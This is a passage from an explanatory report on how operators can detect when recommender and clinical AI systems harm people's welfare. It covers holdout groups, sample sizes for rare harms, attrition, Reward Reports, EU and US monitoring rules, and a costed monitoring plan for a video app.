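A lasting holdout identifies the average effect of everything the company has withheld from the group, including effects that build up slowly. This helps a company that tests each change for two weeks and launches dozens of them. Each change might reduce viewers' sleep by too little for its own test to detect, while all of them together reduce it by half an hour a night. The company would still have to ask both groups about their sleep.

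The comparison depends on keeping the baseline unchanged. If engineers stop maintaining the old feed and it becomes slow, the new one will look better than it is. If the holdout group gets every change except the latest, the comparison measures only the effect of that change.

### Harms too rare to detect

A random comparison can still miss a harm that matters. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 suffers some serious harm without a system and 2 in 10,000 do with it. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold, the number of people needed in each of two equal groups is about

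n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. This comes to about 235,000 people per group. The hospital in the earlier example, which discharges 400 patients a month, would need 98 years to reach the total. A large social media company could find that many people in a day, but it would need about 16 million per group to detect an increase from 1 to 1.1 in 10,000.

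A test that finds no harms is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ, which stays above 5 per cent until p reaches about 3/n. If 3,000 people try a chatbot and none comes to serious harm, the result is still compatible with a rate of 1 in 1,000, which would mean 10,000 people harmed among 10 million users.

Operators can instead count a warning sign that is more common than the harm, such as messages that express despair. But this sign is a surrogate for the harm, and a change to the chatbot may affect how people write without affecting what happens to them.

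### When one group affects the other

Most analyses of randomised comparisons assume that each person's outcome depends only on that person's own assignment. Violations of this assumption, called interference, are likely whenever people share something scarce.

Suppose a clinic can make 100 calls a week, divided evenly between two groups of patients, and each call prevents a tenth of a bad outcome on average. The clinic then starts using software to rank the patients in one group. The software rates their needs as more urgent, so nurses make 70 calls to that group and 30 to the other. These calls prevent 7 bad outcomes in the first group and 3 in the second. A trial comparing the two groups shows a benefit of 4, but the clinic still prevents 10 in total, because the software has only moved calls from one group to the other.

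Randomising whole clinics or towns avoids this, as long as people in different places don't affect one another. For the routing app, researchers would randomise towns and measure travel time for everybody, including residents who don't use the app. Such a trial needs more people, because people in the same place tend to have similar outcomes. With m people in each place and a correlation of r between their outcomes, a trial that assigns each place to one policy needs about 1 + (m − 1)r times as many people as one that randomises individuals. Peltan and colleagues assumed a correlation of only 0.003 within hospitals, but even that would make such a trial about 30 per cent larger with 100 patients per hospital.

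### People who leave before the end

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they may not stay comparable if people drop out. Suppose a company gives a new feed to 1,000 users and keeps 1,000 similar users on the old one. In each group, 200 people start with a well-being score of 40 and 800 with a score of 65, for an average of 60. The new feed lowers the score of each person who started at 40 to 20, and all 200 of them delete the app. It has no effect on the other 800.

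In a survey inside the app, well-being then averages 65 with the new feed and 60 with the old one. The new feed appears to have raised average well-being by 5 points, but it actually lowered it by 4, to 56.

To avoid this error, the company would have to follow everyone it originally assigned, including those who left. VASSPR's researchers could do this for deaths because they linked hospital records to state and national death records. No comparable records exist for well-being. If the company can't reach the 200 people, it can still calculate the lowest and highest averages their answers could have produced. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average for the new feed lies between 52 and 72, so the company can't tell from the survey whether the feed helped or harmed people.

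### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

A test can also end before the system has finished responding to it. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, the platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. It randomly assigned 10 per cent of its users to the campaign. When these users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender raised the videos' scores until one had appeared in the user's feed.

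The researchers compared 100,000 users from the campaign group with 100,000 from the rest. About 18 per cent of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the others. During the campaign week, the campaign group used the app 14.75 per cent more at night and 2.18 per cent more overall. Total use stayed 0.8 to 1 per cent higher for six more weeks. Night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

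Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender learned from the campaign. They say it had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it, and that it adjusted their feeds when the reminders produced new evidence of their tastes. In support, they found that the mix of videos changed and stayed changed after the boost ended. For example, the share of gaming videos rose by about 4 per cent relative to its usual level, and the share of videos about books fell by about 2 per cent. Categories that celebrity fans already tended to watch gained the most.

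Because the platform assigned users at random, there is strong evidence that the campaign increased use. The reason for the increase is less certain. Celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6 per cent in the later weeks, much less than gaming, which counts against the idea that the system had detected users' interest in celebrities. People who stayed up during the campaign may also have formed a habit, and the feed may contain more gaming content at 2 a.m. than at noon. Users also became more likely to play the videos they were shown in almost every category, which could reflect better recommendations or a greater willingness to keep watching.

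The platform's old records would have been little help in predicting this result, because its usual policy rarely showed people such videos late at night and so left few records to reweight. A one-week trial would have shown the initial increase but not how long it lasted. Even the eight-week comparison may understate the effect, since what the recommender learned from the campaign group could also have changed everyone else's feeds.

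Luo and colleagues describe the change as a better match between users and content. That description holds only if people benefit from what they watch, which is doubtful here because the campaign's stated purpose was to get them to sleep. The reported outcomes all measure use, so it is unclear how much sleep anyone lost.

### Withholding a system believed to help

Holdouts are controversial because they deny some people something the operator thinks is good for them. If a hospital believes its software saves lives, it seems wrong to switch it off for randomly chosen patients. Park and colleagues say that ethical concerns have discouraged trials of sepsis systems, although those concerns are about giving patients the system, not withholding it.

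A trial is usually justified by experts' uncertainty about which option is better, and belief in a treatment is not enough to remove that uncertainty. Doctors had good reasons to believe in the heart drugs that turned out to increase deaths, and OVISS gave them reason to expect more from early vasopressin than VASSPR found. VASSPR was also easier to justify than many trials because both thresholds fell within normal practice, doctors could override them, and an independent board reviewed safety every six months.

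Giving an untested system to everyone is risky too. Suppose a group of clinics sees 100,000 patients a year, of whom 5 per cent would have bad outcomes without a new system. The clinics think there is a 90 per cent chance that the system lowers this rate to 4 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it raises it to 6 per cent. Withholding the system from 5,000 patients for a year leads to about 40 extra bad outcomes among them on average, but it gives the clinics a nearly 90 per cent chance of discovering the harm if there is one. If they would otherwise have used the system for another four years, the holdout prevents about 350 bad outcomes on average.

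These figures favour the holdout, but the 5,000 patients bear the harm while the benefit goes mostly to future patients. A staggered rollout reduces this unfairness because everyone eventually gets the system, though it also limits how long the comparison can last. Unfairness is even less of a concern when the service can't reach everyone. Most women in ARMMAN's programme won't get a health worker's call under any policy, so assigning some of the calls by lottery takes little away from the group as a whole.

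A holdout becomes harder to justify as evidence of benefit accumulates. Once a trial has shown that a system saves lives, keeping patients off it just to monitor it would be hard to defend. The hospital could still give everyone the proven version and randomise only the updates, whose benefits are unknown. This would show whether each update improved on the proven version, but the hospital could no longer directly compare using the system with having none.

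## Documentation and monitoring duties that could reveal a divergence

To find and end a divergence, an operator needs a measure of welfare separate from the reward, a holdout group for comparison, and someone with the authority to withdraw the system if the results are bad. If the operator compares only watch time, the holdout group shows nothing about welfare. Voluntary documentation and official rules each provide part of what is needed.

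### What a Reward Report records

The usual document for a machine-learning model is a model card, which describes a trained model's recommended uses, test results and known ethical problems. Gilbert and colleagues designed Reward Reports for systems that change after release. A Reward Report describes what the system optimises and why. Designers start it before release and keep revising it.

| Part of the report | What the designers write down |
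|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, whom to contact, and how long this reward will be in use |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the metrics in the reward, the "oversight metrics" outside it, and known ways of gaming the reward |
| Institutional interface | Whose role the system takes over, whom else it affects, and how they can contest its decisions |
| Implementation | How the reward is built and measured, which effects the designers modelled or left out, and how often they retrain |
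| Evaluation | Tests before and after release, and the standards the system must meet |
| Maintenance | When to revisit the report, what triggers an early revision, and a log of changes |

The designers explain why they watch each oversight metric and why it isn't part of the reward. In their 2022 white paper, Gilbert and colleagues also want designers to list the features and reward metrics they considered and rejected. If the video app's engineers had rejected viewers' ratings in favour of watch time, an outsider could see this in the list and ask why.

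The report also covers three kinds of feedback. In the routing example, the app sends a driver around a jam (control feedback), and engineers retrain it on last month's journeys (behaviour feedback). Then the town closes a street to through traffic because of the app (exogenous feedback). Gilbert and colleagues consider exogenous feedback unavoidable in practice, because no reward and planning horizon can account for everything a system changes, so they want designers to write down their expectations and compare them with what happened. A revision might be due when an oversight metric crosses a threshold, or when a group with the right to demand an audit asks for one.

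A series of model cards would show how each version scored, but not why the designers chose the objective or what evidence would change their minds.

### What the MovieLens report would miss

One of the examples that Gilbert and colleagues wrote is for MovieLens, a film recommendation site that researchers at the University of Minnesota have run since 1997. It ranks films by this reward:

0.9 × rank by predicted rating + 0.1 × rank by recent popularity

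Both ranks run from 0 to 1. Popularity is the number of ratings a film received in the past ten days. A film ranked 0.80 for rating and 0.90 for popularity scores 0.81, which beats the 0.785 scored by a film ranked 0.85 for rating and 0.20 for popularity. According to the report, users rate only films that appear on a page, so a reader could work out that promoting a film may help to keep it popular.

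The report also shows how little the operators would notice. The oversight metrics are the numbers of users, films, ratings and logins, which all measure size or use. The entry for performance standards is "N/A". According to the report, nobody has observed any reward hacking or misalignment. This is weak evidence that there is none, because the report also describes the data as too coarse to detect the site's influence on its users. One reason is that the site records when somebody rates a film, not when they watched it.

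The researchers would revisit the design after a large change in the oversight metrics or after many complaints. Neither would happen if the site gradually narrowed people's tastes while they logged in as often as before. That may be an acceptable risk for a small research site. A regulator who read the same entries in a report on a video app with millions of teenage users would learn that nobody was looking for harm.

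### A log of a growing problem

Another example is a hypothetical deployment of Project Flow, a real traffic simulator, in which California's transport department uses a reinforcement learning system to guide self-driving cars near a motorway exit in Oakland. The reward favours steady speeds and safe gaps between cars. Officials meet with two cities' public works departments about every six weeks, and the log records their decisions.

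In April, the officials report that the system is holding back diesel vehicles. They add diesel traffic to the oversight metrics but change nothing else, because accidents and drivers' complaints have not increased. In May, diesel traffic and diesel congestion at the exit have fallen significantly, and the officials again leave the system alone. In June, residents near neighbouring Emeryville complain about noise and air pollution, because the diesel vehicles are now driving through their streets.

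The log helps the officials trace the cause, and they set up a task force to recommend changes. But the residents suffer the harm before anyone measures it, and the report lists them as stakeholders only after they complain. Lower congestion at the exit even looks like an improvement. A threshold for diesel traffic, agreed in April, could have prompted a review in May.

### Uptake and criticism

Operators show little sign of having adopted Reward Reports. The project page by Gilbert and colleagues links to a template but names no company that uses it. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course* teaches the idea. In *Three seasons of RL*, a post with a co-author of the scheme, Gilbert links adoption to confusion about what reinforcement learning contributes to modern machine learning.

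Commercial secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) argues that developers should share more information about their reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* suggests that releasing reward models brings developers more risk and complexity than benefit, since few outside researchers know how to study them. The article welcomes OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Such a description gives the developer's stated aim but doesn't disclose the reward used in training.

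Documentation may have gaps even when developers cooperate. Gilbert and colleagues had help from the designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022, when they wrote a report on it. They could find no retraining schedule or conditions for revision, and they left the entry on measurement blank. They did note that users gave a thumbs-up to only about 4 per cent of the main version's messages and rarely flagged bad ones, so the ratings might reflect only the best and worst replies. The report contains nothing that would show whether talking to BlenderBot benefited people.

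Model cards give further reason for doubt. *RiskRAG* (2025) cites an analysis of 32,000 model cards in which only 17 per cent had a section on risks and limitations. According to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), developers rarely update their documentation after major changes to a model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between providers' performance claims and results in independent use. Reward Reports require more work than model cards and depend entirely on being updated, so voluntary ones may fare worse.

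### Post-market monitoring under the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. High-risk systems include many AI medical devices and software for hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, but not a video app's feed.

Those requirements include managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a provider may need data on injuries. But Article 72 does not specify which outcomes to measure or require a comparison with people who went without the system. A provider might monitor accuracy carefully and still miss a case like the cancer model, whose AUC rose as more patients died.

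Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, such as deaths, once they establish a causal link with the system or a reasonable likelihood of one. This works for an obvious failure, such as a tenfold overdose, but much less well for a small rise in the death rate, because nobody can tell which patients would otherwise have lived.

The Act is stronger on authority. Providers must correct or withdraw systems that break the rules, and national authorities can order them to do so. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also lets the EU's AI Office demand access to systems it directly supervises, make operators keep data, and fine them.

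The same law postpones the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law does not postpone the monitoring duty in Article 72, which is in a different chapter, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* dates that duty from 2 August 2026 for many regulated products. In practice, the duty seems to have little force until the requirements it refers to apply.

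Many systems already on the market when the rules start to apply may remain exempt for longer, because the rules cover them only if their design later changes significantly. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The original Act provided for a binding template for monitoring plans. According to the legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. That guidance could recommend outcome measures and comparison groups.

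### Systemic risks under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act does cover video apps with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these platforms must assess the systemic risks of their services, including their recommender systems, at least once a year. These risks include "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being". Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring attention to welfare, but the platform chooses how to measure it.

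The Act does not require a randomised comparison either. Article 38 requires platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling. But comparing that feed's users with everyone else would be misleading, because people who choose it may already be worried about their screen time.

Article 40 gives approved researchers access to platform data for studying systemic risks. The Commission's detailed rules, which took effect in October 2025, mention A/B test results as an example of what researchers can request. If a platform has run a long test, researchers could use the results to look for harms that the company ignored. But they can't obtain answers to questions that nobody asked the users, and Article 40 does not let them make a platform run a new experiment.

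Platforms must reduce the risks they find, pay for an annual independent audit, and have compliance officers who are independent of the operating teams. The Commission has plenty of authority, including the power to fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover, but using it depends on evidence that the platform has little reason to produce.

### Medical devices and NIST's monitoring categories

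In the United States, makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also order further studies of some devices and seek a recall. The reports cover welfare outcomes, but they have no comparison group and, like hospitals' own records, miss many harms.

The FDA also lets makers of AI devices agree with it in advance on which changes they may make and how they will test those changes. This resembles the maintenance part of a Reward Report, although the tests may cover only accuracy. In September 2025, the agency asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and what should trigger a response when performance falls. The request created no new duties.

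NIST's broader study of monitoring, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), draws on three workshops and 87 papers to define six kinds of monitoring. Five cover whether a system works, runs reliably, serves its users well, resists attack and obeys the law. The sixth covers large-scale impacts, and its question is "Does the system promote human flourishing?"

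Rao and colleagues list metrics for benefits to people as an unsolved problem. They limit their study to AI systems and the components that interact with them directly, leaving out broader social indicators. Their main aim is to document gaps in current practice, so the publication imposes no duties. One gap concerns authority. A workshop participant said it was unclear what operators plan to do once monitoring detects an anomaly.

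| | Separate welfare measure | Comparison group | Authority to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Reports | Possible, as an oversight metric | Not required | Whoever the operator names |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Not specified | Not required | Providers and regulators |
| Digital Services Act | Well-being risks, measured as the platform chooses | Not required | Platforms and the Commission |
| FDA rules | Deaths and serious injuries | Only in some studies | Makers and the FDA |
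| NIST's 2026 study | A category without a metric | Not required | None |

### A minimal plan for a video app

An operator could meet all three conditions without waiting for a law to require it. Suppose the video app has 10 million users and earns $200 million a year. The operator keeps a random 100,000 users on the newest-first feed for a year and compares them with a random 100,000 on the current feed.

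Every three months, the company invites 20,000 new people from each group to answer a few questions about their sleep and how they have felt. It contacts them outside the app to include people who have deleted it. If 30 per cent reply, each survey will have 6,000 responses per group, which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 SD. That is slightly smaller than the effect Allcott and colleagues found for leaving Facebook. Combining all four surveys lowers the detectable difference to about 0.026 SD, if the effect is steady. The company also phones 1,000 of the people who don't reply to check whether their answers would have been different.

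Before the first survey, the company writes down one main outcome and a rule for acting on it. For example, if well-being over the year is lower on the current feed and the 95 per cent interval excludes zero, everyone returns to the newest-first feed until the engineers fix the problem. A senior employee whose pay doesn't depend on engagement applies the rule and reports to the board. The company publishes the rule and the results in its Reward Report.

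With invented but plausible prices, a year would cost:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 48,000 survey answers at $5 each | $240,000 |
| 1,000 phone interviews at $40 each | $40,000 |
| Two engineers to maintain the old feed | $400,000 |
| Lost revenue from shorter viewing | $860,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,540,000** |

The last item assumes that people on the old feed watch for 40 minutes a day instead of 70, as in the earlier table of four policies, and that revenue is proportional to watch time. The total is about 0.8 per cent of revenue. A smaller app would spend a larger share of its revenue, because it would need just as many answers. If the current feed turns out to be better for users, the 100,000 people who went without it will also have been worse off.

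In the earlier table, the feed with autoplay and late-night alerts lowered welfare from 50 to 45. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 20, that is a fall of 0.25 SD, which the first survey would almost certainly detect. But the feed ranked by predicted watch time, which scored 55, would pass under the plan, even though ranking by viewers' ratings would have scored 60. One holdout group can show that people are worse off than at the baseline, but showing that a better policy was available would take another group, on the feed ranked by ratings.

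The plan would also miss very rare harms and harms to people who never use the app. Surveying viewers' partners about their own sleep would cover some of these people, but it would cost more.

### When the welfare measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law applies to welfare measures too. Once a company knows that it will lose its feed if the score is low, it has a reason to raise the score by any means available. It could show cheerful clips in the days before a survey, or stop sending alerts for a week so that people sleep better.

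Picking the best of many results can inflate the score even if nobody intends to cheat. If the engineers test 100 changes that have no effect on well-being, each with a survey of 6,000 people per group, and keep the one with the best result, chance alone would make that change appear to raise well-being by about 0.046 SD. If the company announced this as a benefit, a survey of new people would probably not find it.

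The plan limits this problem by using the yearly survey only to test the feed, keeping it out of the training reward and the engineers' choice of changes. Engineers can use other surveys to improve the feed. Random survey dates make it harder to improve the feed temporarily for the yearly survey. An outside body can draw the questions from a larger set and add a measure that the company doesn't know about in advance, such as sleep recorded by volunteers' watches. If people report sleeping better but their watches show no change, the reported improvement is suspect.

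Keeping a measure entirely secret prevents viewers and regulators from challenging it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the outcome, the decision rule and the results, but keep the exact questions and dates private until the survey is over. The company could still learn over several years what kinds of question to expect, but it would get only one result a year to learn from, whereas a feed trained on watch time gets a new signal with every clip.
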